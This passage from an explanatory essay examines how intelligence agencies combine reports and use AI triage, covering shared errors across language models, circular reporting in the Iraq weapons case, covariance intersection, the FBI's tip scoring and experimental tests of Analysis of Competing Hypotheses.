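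Models err together partly because some questions are hard or badly written. In Kohli's test, the right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so some shared errors may be defensible readings. But the difficulty of the questions, judged by how much the annotators disagreed, explained only about 7 per cent of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5 per cent with a finer grouping. Models also err together on tasks with firmer answers. Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them. That is 5.2 per cent, more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Pairwise figures can therefore make a large panel look safer than it is. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent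 and the best single model 90.5, although for 98.4 per cent of the questions at least one of the 15 had the right answer.

Choosing models from different developers helps less than it should. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26 in one measurement, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. In another measurement, that share rose slightly. Chen is more hopeful about panels of equally good models that fail on different questions, but an agency can identify such panels only by testing candidates on cases with known answers.

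None of these researchers tested intelligence reports, and newer models will answer more of these questions correctly. However, there is reason to expect more shared errors in fusion. In all these tests, every model got the same questions, and the questions were mostly sound. Two models that read the same case file share the file's errors as well as their own. If a clerk has filed the chlorine order under the wrong Paul Weber, a second model will read the same misfiled order. The telephone call that would have cleared up the Illinois pump case would have been a good check because it reached a fact outside the file.

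### One claim counted three times

Combining reports raises the same problem of independence. The usual tool is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. An analyst starts with the odds of the hypothesis before the evidence and multiplies them by each new report's ratio.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a warehouse holds explosives, which is odds of 1 to 99. An informant reports explosives there, and informants of this kind are ten times as likely to say so when it is true as when it is false. The odds become 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 per cent. If two more equally reliable informants, who have never met the first or each other, report the same thing, the odds become 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91 per cent. The best argument for fusion is that it can combine fairly weak reports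 into strong evidence in this way.

Suppose the three reports come from the police, a customs office and a foreign service, and all three agencies heard the claim from the same man. The second and third reports add nothing, since they would exist whether or not he was right. Given the first report, their likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability should stay at 9 per cent. An analyst who treats the reports as independent and multiplies their likelihood ratios gets 91 per cent. This is circular reporting, in which one original claim returns through several channels and people count it as several confirmations.

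Many cases lie between these two. Three informants may have read the same newspaper, or want the same reward. The general rule is to estimate how much more probable each new report is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, given the evidence already counted. If that ratio is 2 for both the second and third reports, the probability of the hypothesis is 29 per cent. Analysts can rarely quantify this dependence, but they can at least find out whether the informants know each other.

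### The sources on Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate for Congress that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological weapons, but no such plants existed. On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell described the supposed plants to the UN Security Council, citing four human sources who appeared to confirm one another.

A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reconstructed the sourcing in 2005. Most of the detail came from one Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who produced almost a hundred reports. German intelligence passed these on, and American officers never questioned him before the war. He admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up. A second asylum seeker supplied one report and later withdrew it. An Iraqi exile group had brought forward the third source, a defector. The Defense Intelligence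 Agency issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it did not recall his report, which returned to circulation and reached both the estimate and Powell's speech.

Several people told similar stories, so this was not circular reporting in the strict sense, and the commission found no sign that the exile group had coached Curveball. But the stories were similar partly because many people who wanted asylum, money or a war knew what Western governments were looking for. A false report was therefore a good deal more likely than the analysts assumed. A hundred reports from one man also look like strong evidence in a file. The agencies' prior was well above 1 per cent because Iraq had hidden a real biological weapons programme until 1995. Near-certainty was the correct conclusion from a high prior and four apparent confirmations, but the inputs were wrong.

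Reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Niger fit the textbook pattern better. In 2001 and 2002 a foreign service, widely reported to be Italy's, sent the CIA accounts of a deal whose details came from forged documents. When the documents themselves reached the American embassy in Rome in October 2002, they looked like new evidence to anyone who didn't know the earlier accounts were based on them. The International Atomic Energy Agency exposed the forgeries in March 2003. President George W. Bush had cited the British government on the point, and it has always maintained that it had separate evidence.

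Secrecy made it easier to count one source twice. In February 2004 Jami Miscik, then head of the CIA's analysts, told them that an internal review had found single sources appearing under several different descriptions. The agency varies descriptions to protect its sources, and a reader who sees "an engineer with direct access" in one report and "a well-placed official" in another may well think they are two people.

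Software could have prevented some of this. Linking a fabrication notice to every report and estimate that relies on the fabricator is ordinary database work and needs no AI. A language model could detect that two services' accounts of Niger share the same odd details. Curveball is a harder case because his reports did not repeat each other and comparing texts would not have shown that they were false, so somebody needed to question him.

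### How engineers avoid double counting

Engineers who combine readings from radar, sonar and cameras have worked on the problem of counting the same information more than once since the 1990s, because their networks pass estimates around automatically. Suppose two aircraft each estimate a ship's position with a typical error of 2 kilometres. If the errors are independent, averaging the estimates reduces the error to 1.4 kilometres. If the second aircraft has only relayed the first one's estimate, the error is still 2 kilometres, but the system will calculate it as 1.4. If the same estimate circulates until the system has counted it ten times, the calculated error falls to 0.6 kilometres, although the actual error is still 2.

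Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a remedy in 1997 called covariance intersection. Standard fusion adds up the precision of the estimates, where precision is one divided by the variance (the square of the typical error). With variances P₁ and P₂, the fused variance P follows from

1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂.

Covariance intersection gives the estimates weights that add up to one:

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂, with ω between 0 and 1.

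Because the weights add up to one, a repeated estimate cannot add precision. For the two aircraft, any choice of weights gives a typical error of 2 kilometres. With this method, the fused estimate never overstates its certainty as long as neither input does, even if the inputs depend on each other in unknown ways.

Covariance intersection, which doesn't assume that sensors' errors are independent, still improves estimates when the sensors have different strengths. Suppose a radar measures distance well and direction badly, with variances of 1 and 100, and a camera does the reverse. With equal weights, the fused variance is about 2 for both measurements, compared with 100 for each sensor's weaker measurement. If the errors were known to be independent, standard fusion would reduce the variance to about 1.

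For the three informants, the same rule means raising each likelihood ratio to the power of one third before multiplying. Three ratios of 10 then combine to 10, and the probability is 9 per cent. That is correct if all three are repeating one man's story, but if they are independent the probability should be 91 per cent, and an analyst who always used this rule would miss real plots. The father's warning and the intercepts from Yemen before Christmas 2009, for example, were independent, and treating them as possible copies would have given analysts another reason not to act.

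Allowing for possible dependence between sources reduces false alarms but increases missed threats. Only knowing where each claim came from reduces both. When engineers can trace which readings two estimates share, they subtract the shared part. An intelligence agency can do the same if it records each claim's origin. Neither method protects against a fabricator like Curveball, because both assume that each input's stated reliability is accurate.

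### What triage by AI has done

The best measurements of AI triage come from computer security, where the problem is fairly similar to intelligence fusion. Programs watch a company's network and raise alerts, nearly all of them harmless, and analysts decide which to pursue. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that large operations receive tens of thousands of alerts a day. *CORTEX* (2025) cites one study with false-positive rates close to 99 per cent and industry surveys with rates of 40 to 45 per cent. The rates probably differ because of different definitions as well as different networks. Computer security is also useful for research because someone can plant attacks and then count how many the system found.

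Language models have done very well in small tests, but their scores depend on the mix of real and false alerts. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 96 of 100 alerts correctly, recognising all 50 real attacks and 46 of the 50 false alerts. On another set of 35, GPT-5 dismissed all 30 false alerts and caught four of the five attacks. Half of the alerts in the larger set were real, a far higher share than on an ordinary day. If Claude performed at the same rates on 10,000 alerts of which 100 were real, it would pass on all 100 along with about 800 false ones. Only 11 per cent of the alerts it passed on would be real, compared with 93 per cent in the test. An analyst would still have far fewer alerts to review, about 900 instead of 10,000.

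*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) comes much closer to real conditions. Its system started from about 420,000 events a day, fused the signals of several detectors into fewer than a hundred alerts, and used a language model to close those it classified as harmless. The model cut false alarms from about 33 a day to about 3. However, it also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the fusion stage had detected, depending on the model used, which removed those attacks from the analysts' queue. The system's detection rate fell from 53 per cent of all attacks to between 30 and 37 per cent.

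The researchers then let the model close an alert only when it reported high confidence and a risk below a set limit. For the model that had dismissed 17 attacks, this rule recovered 6 of them but added 4.6 false alarms a day. This is the same trade-off as in the threshold table, here with measured numbers. The model never cited an event that was missing from the evidence, so its errors did not come from invented events. Running it a second time would not have helped either, because it gave identical verdicts on all 169 alerts when the researchers repeated the triage with the same settings.

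The FBI similarly uses AI between the public and its investigators. Its National Threat Operations Center in West Virginia receives four to five thousand calls and emails a day, according to MeriTalk's *FBI Keys on AI Enhanced Capabilities for Law Enforcement*. The Department of Justice's public inventory of AI uses describes an algorithm that scores tips so that people review the highest-scoring ones first. In May 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, said that AI now transcribes each call, summarises the threat, compares it with other open complaints and gives every tip a "lead value", according to Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026).

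Tip screening can miss real threats as well as raise false alarms. In January 2018 a caller warned the FBI's tip centre about Nikolas Cruz, but staff did not pass the warning to the Miami office. Less than six weeks later he killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. The FBI has since used AI to look for missed warnings. Cynthia Kaiser, a senior official in its cyber division, told an industry event that a language program rereads tips after a person has handled them to check for anything missed, MeriTalk reported. She said the program learned from the work of experienced tip-takers. It is therefore a useful guard against mistakes caused by haste and tiredness, but a weaker one against whatever experienced tip-takers habitually overlook, because it will have learned to overlook the same things.

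No false-alarm rate or miss rate for the FBI's tip scores appears to be public. Patel offered successes, including a school massacre in North Carolina that he said the FBI had stopped after AI helped to triage a tip, but the only accuracy figure he gave was 80 per cent, for translation. He also wrote that AI had no role at the bureau when he arrived in 2025, although the FBI had listed 19 uses of it the year before. The government's own safeguards do not make up for the missing error rates. The FBI disclosed nine "high-impact" AI uses already in operation in January 2026 and had completed the required risk management for none of them, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The Justice Department then missed the April deadline. By August the FBI had approved 139 AI uses, compared with 50 in the published list.

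GAO's *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026), an audit for Congress, gives some figures on what happens after triage. It covers the FBI's assessments, the preliminary inquiries that agents may open without specific evidence of wrongdoing. From 2018 to 2024 the FBI opened and closed about 124,000 assessments of the kind that usually starts with a tip, and about 14 per cent became investigations. At the tip centre's reported volume, that is at most about one assessment for every hundred calls and emails, and one investigation for every 600 or 700. These ratios are rough because many assessments start with informants or other agencies, and several callers may report the same thing.

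An assessment that closes without an investigation may still have concerned a real threat, either because the threat fell outside federal law or because an agent missed it, and opening an investigation doesn't prove there was a threat. But the audit shows that the FBI already records an outcome for every assessment. By comparing those outcomes with the lead values AI assigned, it could learn whether high-scoring tips lead to investigations more often than low-scoring ones. To learn how often real threats receive low scores, it would also have to send agents to check a random sample of low-scoring tips, which would otherwise go unchecked.

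### More facts about one person, or more people to compare

AI should cut false alarms when it adds facts to a question that somebody has already asked. Resolving identities is the clearest case. A program that compares dates of birth as well as names will remove nearly every coincidental match like the one between the two Paul Webers, because birth dates spread over sixty years have about 22,000 possible values. If the records contain a date of birth, the software can do this for every name in the file. It can also look for innocent explanations that a hurried analyst may never check, such as a flight that accounts for a foreign login.

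Removing duplicates works in much the same way. After a threatening video spreads online, hundreds of people may report it, and a model that recognises their reports as one claim saves hours of reading and prevents a false impression of corroboration. The FBI's comparison of new tips with earlier complaints could do this. But if the system treats each matching complaint as support and raises the lead value, it would count five hundred people who saw one video as five hundred witnesses. It is unclear from Patel's account how the system counts matches.

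False alarms multiply when AI searches for connections that nobody had a reason to suspect. A set of 10,000 records contains about 50 million possible pairs. If a program wrongly links one unrelated pair in a million, it produces about 50 false links. With 100,000 records, there are about 5 billion pairs, and the same program produces about 5,000 false links. Ten times as many records therefore produce a hundred times as many false links, but only about ten times as many real ones if the new records contain plotters in the same proportion. False links grow even faster when the program searches for suspicious groups of three. Human analysts avoided this problem because they could not compare 5 billion pairs by hand.

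More databases can have the same effect on a single person. Suppose an agency checks everyone against 20 sources, each of which contains something odd about 1 per cent of innocent people. If one oddity is enough for an alert, the system flags 18 per cent of innocent people, or 1.8 million in the country of 10 million. If it takes two, the system flags about 170,000. That second figure also assumes that the oddities are independent, and they often aren't. A person who travels for work may look odd in airline, banking and telephone records for the same reason.

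An agency can keep the number of false links steady by demanding closer matches as its files grow. To limit false links to 50 among 100,000 records, the program could wrongly link only one in every 100 million unrelated pairs. A rule that strict will tend to reject matches between records that differ by a letter or two. In 2009, the State Department missed Abdulmutallab's visa because his surname was misspelt.

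## Do structured analytic techniques reduce confirmation bias?

Better matching would have separated the two Paul Webers, but it would not have stopped the analyst from counting a holiday in Egypt as evidence of an attack. Since long before they had AI, intelligence agencies have tried to prevent this kind of error by teaching structured analytic techniques, which are fixed procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased.

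The best-known structured analytic technique is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, set out in a 1999 book. After the failures over 9/11 and Iraq, Congress told US intelligence agencies in 2004 to use such techniques, and British agencies made similar reforms. Niemoczynski (2025) writes in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, published by the CIA, that Heuer's work "remains widely influential today". Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the method a "surprisingly effective, proven process", though hardly anyone had tested it when he wrote that.

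### How ACH ranks hypotheses

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) has eight steps. The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis and the relevant evidence, then makes a matrix with hypotheses as columns and evidence as rows. The analyst rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, usually from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), and removes evidence that fits all the hypotheses equally well. The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings and ranks the hypothesis with the total closest to zero as the most likely. Finally, the analyst checks whether the ranking depends on one or two doubtful items, writes a report that also covers the rejected hypotheses, and lists future events that would confirm or contradict the conclusion.

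Heuer left out the positive ratings on purpose. He thought that analysts settle on a favourite hypothesis early and then easily find support for it, because most evidence fits several hypotheses. Evidence against a hypothesis should be harder to explain away. The idea resembles Karl Popper's account of science, in which no number of white swans proves that all swans are white but one black swan disproves it.

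Suppose the fusion centre's analyst applies ACH to Weber, after establishing that the chlorine was linked to someone else with the same name. One hypothesis is that he photographed the pumping station for his studies, the other that he was planning an attack. The analyst has now called the university, and the guard has added that Weber claimed to be a tourist. The table gives the analyst's ratings alongside invented probabilities for each fact under each hypothesis.

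| Evidence | ACH rating, study | ACH rating, attack | Probability if study | Probability if attack | Ratio, study to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He photographed the pumps closely | +2 | +2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| He rented the van in his own name | +1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 2 |
| The university confirms a thesis on pumps | +2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 10 |
| He told the guard he was a tourist | −1 | +1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1/4 |
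| **Result** | **−1** | **0** | | | **5** |

A student has little reason to lie to a guard, so the tourist story counts against the study hypothesis. Nothing in the matrix counts against the attack hypothesis, since an attacker might well use his own name or be writing a thesis. ACH therefore ranks the attack hypothesis first, and Weber's flat is searched.

Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood ratios instead. If the four facts are independent, the result is 1 × 2 × 10 × ¼, so together they are five times as probable if Weber was studying. If one in a thousand people who photograph pumping stations is planning an attack, the odds that Weber was studying rise to about 5,000 to 1. ACH has no step for entering that base rate.

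ACH does not penalize a hypothesis for a fact that is merely improbable under it. Counting penalties is not itself a mistake, since Bayes' rule can also be applied that way if each hypothesis loses log(1/p) points for every fact, where p is the probability of that fact under the hypothesis. With base-10 logarithms, the study hypothesis loses 1.24 points in Weber's case and the attack hypothesis loses 1.94. The difference, 0.70, is the logarithm of 5. Under Bayes' rule, the attack hypothesis loses 1.10 points for the thesis, more than either hypothesis loses for any other item, but under ACH it loses nothing for the thesis.

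Heuer's instructions do not define "consistent", so the analyst could also have legitimately rated the thesis as inconsistent with an attack. A rating of −1 would produce a tie, and −2 would put study first. The conclusion therefore depends on which of the three ratings the analyst prefers. The British defence ministry's handbook, which also calls its method ACH, tells analysts to ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, score the answer from 0 to 4 and add up the scores. That version puts study first. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes it as a significant departure from ACH whose users would still believe they were applying ACH.

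### What happened when researchers tested it

Confirmation bias occurs among trained analysts. In 1989 Martin Tolcott and colleagues gave pairs of US Army intelligence analysts a battlefield scenario and asked which route the enemy would take to attack. The pairs then received three batches of reports, each supporting the two likely routes equally. Their confidence in their first choice still tended to rise. They usually recognised when a report contradicted that choice, but gave such reports less weight and sometimes dismissed them as deliberate deception.

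In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues tested whether Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) would prevent confirmation bias. They recruited 24 employees of a large research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, and asked them what caused an explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. Everyone read the same 60 pieces of evidence in four batches and divided 100 points among three possible causes after each batch. Twelve randomly chosen participants learned ACH and filled in its matrix as they read. The other twelve read without using ACH and rated the evidence at the end.

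The researchers measured bias as the correlation between a person's confidence in a cause and the support they saw for it in the next batch of evidence. The correlation was 0.36 without ACH and 0.28 with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among people who had never been analysts, the effect was large, with a correlation of 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among former analysts, the correlation was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, which could also be chance. These subgroups had only five or seven members each, so even the large effect needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Still, ACH seemed to help only the non-analysts, although Heuer designed it for analysts. The former analysts were also less biased without ACH, which left less for it to correct.

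Nobody has conclusively established why the Iowa's gun turret exploded, so the experiment could not show whether ACH made anyone more accurate. Dhami and colleagues used a problem with a known answer. They tested 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average. Half of them, chosen at random, first had half a day's training in ACH. All 50 then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population (5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent) and how common 12 characteristics were in each, such as speaking a certain language or having a job. If the characteristics are treated as independent, Bayes' rule makes the third tribe the most likely, at 46 per cent, followed by the largest tribe at 31.

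Nine of the 25 analysts who used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) chose the right tribe, as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. Random guessing would have been right one time in four. Only three of the ACH group took account of the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 of the untrained group. This is probably the most worrying result for fusion, because the threats it looks for are rare.

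ACH reduced some signs of confirmation bias but not others. The trained analysts more often considered how well each clue distinguished between the tribes, but they were no more likely to look for future evidence that might prove them wrong. The untrained analysts also showed less bias than the theory behind ACH assumes. Of the 20 whose method was clear, only four relied on supporting evidence alone, while the other 16 weighed evidence for and against.

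The same 50 analysts also estimated the probability of each tribe in a questionnaire, which the researchers analysed separately. Their estimates were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points in the ACH group and 21 in the other, a gap that could be chance. Both groups gave the four tribes probabilities that added up to far more than 100 per cent, averaging 177 with ACH and 154 without. The ACH group was much better at judging which clues were informative, but they combined the clues by a poor rule, and their probabilities were no better.

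Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, six cases in which a graffiti painter was either a gang member or a street artist. Real reports rarely include percentages, so the evidence used phrases such as "highly likely" and the letter-and-number grades that NATO intelligence officers give to informants. Half the participants used ACH as a common software tool implements it, and the other half used no particular method. The cases had no right answer, so the researchers checked whether people's judgements were consistent with one another and with Bayes' rule. ACH did not improve consistency on any of these tests. In pairs of mirror-image cases, the ACH group's answers within each pair differed by 22 points on average, against 18 in the other group.

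ACH users also gave weight to evidence that contained no information. A claim from an informant who is as likely to be wrong as right should not change how likely either hypothesis is. In the matrices, such a claim moved the scores about a third as far as one that was certain to be true, because participants rated it as consistent with whichever hypothesis it mentioned.

Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment that bears directly on circular reporting. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a method that takes people through Bayes' rule in steps. Two of the clues were perfectly correlated, so the second added no information. ACH users tended to rate both as independent evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the duplication more obvious, apparently because they copied the first row's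 ratings into the second. An analyst who enters three agencies' versions of one informant's story in three rows of a matrix would make the same mistake.

Other trials have had similar results. A researcher at King's College London tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office teaches British analysts, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraq's biological weapons. ACH had no significant effect on confirmation bias or on the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. But the groups were small, so the experiment had only about a 45 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit. In another trial, 191 law students chose what to investigate about a suspect. Those trained in ACH mostly asked questions that might clear the suspect, but so did those who had only read about cognitive bias. Only a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

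Dhami has since tested the layout of the ACH matrix and how analysts naturally reason, but not ACH as a whole. In an experiment with 161 people at a British university, putting the hypotheses in rows, rather than in columns as ACH does, made participants less likely to choose a hypothesis on supporting evidence alone. A second experiment classified 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, who had no instructions to use ACH, by the answers they chose. Two thirds weighed evidence on both sides, 19 per cent counted only supporting evidence, and 15 per cent counted only evidence against, as ACH requires. Nearly all of those who weighed both sides changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, compared with only three of the nine who counted only evidence against.

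This literature contains less evidence than the number of publications suggests. The Iowa experiment appeared again in a journal in 2008, with Paul Lehner as first author, and two papers cover the same 50 British analysts. Mandel or Dhami worked on most of the other experiments described here. Mandel also co-wrote the review that found little or no overall benefit from ACH in six experiments and advised agencies not to require it. The trials at King's College London and with the law students therefore matter more, because other researchers ran them and also found no benefit.

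### What did make judgements more accurate

Correcting and averaging the British analysts' answers after they had finished produced a much larger gain in accuracy. The researchers first adjusted each person's four probabilities by the smallest amount that would make them add up to 100 per cent. An analyst who had answered 40, 30, 60 and 50, a total of 180, would lose 20 points from each and end with 20, 10, 40 and 30. This correction reduced the average error from 23 points to 15, or by 35 per cent. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9 points, 61 per cent below the original. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three analysts.

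These gains are partly arithmetical. Random answers also improved when the researchers corrected and averaged them, because the average of many random answers approaches 25 per cent for each tribe, which is wrong by only 13.5 points on this problem. An analyst who ignored all 12 clues and gave each tribe's share of the population would have been wrong by 9.5 points, about the same as the corrected average of 50 people. But averaging the analysts' answers also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which it could not do for random answers. The analysts' answers therefore contained some real information, and averaging removed much of the noise that had hidden it.

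Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) seems to reduce the benefit of averaging people's judgments. Karvetski and colleagues asked participants for probabilities before and after they used ACH. The averaged probabilities were more accurate before ACH than after, and the gap grew with the size of the group. If a procedure makes everyone discard the same evidence, they will tend to make the same errors, which averaging cannot remove.

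Short training can also help. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 analysts brief lessons in setting out a problem as a tree of case counts. Before the lessons, 53 per cent of them consistently chose the hypothesis they had just rated more probable. Afterwards, 83 per cent did. The analysts were tested immediately after the training, so it is unclear how long the improvement lasts.

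Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested a 40-minute session that explained common biases and used a business case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The participants were 71 experts who assess risks such as floods and terrorism for a European government, and 118 master's students. The experts were less biased than the students, and bias fell in both groups after the session. Everyone had the training, so some of the improvement may come from taking a similar test twice. After the session, the experts' average scores were still above 0.35 on a scale where 0 means no confirmation bias and 1 means bias on every question.

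The two tests measured different things, which is why that result seems to contradict the finding that most Dutch analysts weighed both sides. The Dutch analysts received all the evidence and had to combine it. The risk experts had to say which evidence they would look for, and they tended to choose evidence that would support the hypothesis. Weber's analyst and the Illinois fusion centre also made mistakes in choosing which evidence to look for.

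IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded four university teams to develop better analytic methods in a programme called CREATE. One team, led from Monash University in Australia, tested its method with 25 groups of six to nine people. Members of each group built a network of causes and evidence with probabilities attached, and revised it after seeing one another's answers. On three reasoning problems, the groups outperformed 58 people working alone with ordinary office software by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations, a very large difference. The trial could not separate the effects of the network, the training and the group work, and the team wrote the problems itself. It does show that software-supported structure can help when the structure is a sound model of probability and several people contribute to it.

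### How well calibrated are working analysts?

Actual intelligence forecasts have a much better record than the British analysts' poor performance might suggest. Mandel and Alan Barnes compared 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian strategic intelligence unit's reports with what happened. The forecasts had good calibration, meaning that events the analysts called 80 per cent likely happened about 80 per cent of the time. They also had good discrimination, meaning that the analysts gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't. Both matter, because a forecaster who gives every event the same probability, equal to the overall rate at which events happen, can have perfect calibration and no discrimination.

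The analysts' main error was too little confidence. Events they thought likely happened more often than they had said, and events they thought unlikely happened less often. Moving the probabilities closer to 0 or 100 per cent could correct much of this. Like the correction to the tribe probabilities, this takes the analyst no extra work, but the agency needs past forecasts to know how far to move the probabilities.

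The Canadian analysts knew their regions and had time, colleagues and managers who reviewed their reports, while the British participants were mostly beginners solving an unfamiliar puzzle alone. Many strategic questions are also fairly easy to forecast, such as whether a stable government will survive another six months. Good calibration on those questions is weak evidence of whether a fusion centre is right to suspect one person among millions, and nobody has published a comparable score for such judgements.

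US intelligence agencies have also run a classified prediction market, in which analysts trade on the outcome of events. Its forecasts were more accurate than those in conventional reports on the same questions. Conventional reports seldom give numbers, so the researchers had other analysts estimate the probabilities the reports implied. Part of the market's advantage may therefore come from the reports' vague wording, which decision-makers also have to interpret.

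### The case for keeping ACH

Defenders of ACH can cite a trial by Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reports that the trial showed a significant advantage for ACH over less formal approaches. Cheikes and colleagues call its results mixed, since ACH helped analysts find the correct answer to one problem but not to the other.

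Most of the research on both sides uses small samples, and a study of 50 analysts could easily miss a useful effect. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in error in that trial ran from 2 points in ACH's favour to 11 points against it, which limits how large a benefit ACH could have had. An improvement big enough to justify compulsory training would very probably have shown up, at least on this kind of problem.

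The tasks were also artificial, since real cases don't come with exact percentages and a prisoner under a truth serum. Dhami and colleagues reply that ACH should work better on a tidy problem than a messy one, so there is no reason to expect it to do better in practice. This is persuasive about the ranking rule, which suits vague evidence no better than exact evidence, but less persuasive about the earlier steps. The researchers gave participants every hypothesis and every clue, so the experiment could not show whether ACH helps people think of hypotheses they would otherwise miss. The Illinois centre missed a hypothesis in this way. If somebody there had been required to list "Mimlitz logged in himself, from Russia" as a hypothesis, the next step would have been to call him. Nobody seems to have tested this part of ACH properly.

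ACH may also be useful as a record of which alternatives an analyst examined, which a finished report often does not show. Heuer recommends it for controversial questions, when analysts want to leave an audit trail of what they considered. But a matrix is useful to a reviewer only if it describes the analyst's actual reasoning. Of the 25 British analysts who used ACH, nine reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, and 24 applied the rating scale inconsistently from one clue to the next, so the matrices would often not have shown a reviewer the reasons for the judgement. Analysts may not need ACH to leave such a record, since 16 of the 25 untrained analysts drew a matrix without being asked. No experiment in this group gave matrices to reviewers and counted how many errors they found.

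Some defenders would add that these analysts did not do ACH properly. Only five of the 25 ranked the tribes by inconsistency alone, as the method requires, and most added up the evidence for and against, as the untrained analysts did. The trial is therefore a weak test of ACH as Heuer designed it, but a good test of what an agency gets from half a day's training. Adding up both kinds of evidence was also an improvement on ranking by inconsistency alone, so it would make little sense to train analysts to follow that rule more strictly.

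### Building the procedure into software

Software would prevent the bookkeeping lapses, since it can apply one scale to every cell, add up correctly and reject a conclusion that contradicts the matrix until the analyst explains why. But the online form in the graffiti experiment already did much of this. It turned each rating into a score and weighted it for credibility and relevance, as the standard ACH tool does, with instructions for reading the totals. Participants' judgements were no better and slightly less repeatable. Automating ACH's ranking rule would give every analyst in an agency the same error and make it look more rigorous.

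A better program would keep the matrix but fill each cell with the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true, instead of the undefined word "consistent". The analyst would enter a base rate before seeing any evidence, and the program would treat reports with a common origin as one item. It could then apply Bayes' rule and show which cells most influenced the result. In Weber's case, that would direct a supervisor to the thesis and the lie to the guard.

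None of this guarantees accuracy, because people would still have to guess the probabilities, including how reliable a source like Curveball is. The step-by-step Bayesian method that Karvetski and colleagues tested against ACH did not improve accuracy either.

There is better support for having the program collect probabilities from three or more analysts before they see one another's answers, adjust each analyst's probabilities so that they add up correctly, and average the results. This is cheap, needs no AI and suits fusion centres, which could ask colleagues in neighbouring states. Replacing the three analysts with three language models would probably help less, because models share many of their errors. Analysts who rely on the same summary can also share errors, so at least one should work from the original records.

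The program should also keep the uncorrected answers and, where possible, record the actual outcomes. An agency needs a few hundred past judgements with known outcomes before it can tell whether its analysts are too cautious or too alarmed and correct their judgements, as the Canadian researchers did.

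## Does AI correct an analyst's confirmation bias or reinforce it?

The structured techniques leave the reading and searching to the analyst. A language model can do both, so it might have found the thesis on pumps that Weber's analyst never asked about. It might also have restated the analyst's suspicion in better prose and cited sources for it.

### How a question can carry its own answer

AI can reinforce a belief by three routes, and they need different remedies.

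An analyst's wording can steer a model's answer even when the model has all the evidence. Suppose the analyst gives the model Weber's whole file, then makes either a leading request, "Show that Weber was preparing an attack on the reservoir," or a neutral one, "What was Weber doing at the reservoir?" A reliable assistant would reach the same conclusion either way, because the file is the same.

When the model has to search for evidence, the wording of the analyst's question can bias what it finds. An analyst who asks "Whom did Weber meet in Egypt to plan the attack?" has assumed a meeting and a plan, and the search tool will return whatever comes closest, perhaps the name of a hotel receptionist. Asking "What did Weber do in Egypt?" could instead return evidence that he took a diving course.

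Even when the analyst's question is neutral, the model can test its own explanation by seeking agreement. Suppose it has guessed that Weber is a plotter and has time for one more check. If it asks whether Weber has photographed other waterworks, a yes would look like support, but the likelihood ratio would be close to 1 because a plotter and a student of pumps would both probably have done so. Asking the university why Weber photographs pumps could produce evidence for or against the guess. Analysts can reword their own questions, but the model writes these checks.

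### What a stated goal does to an analysis

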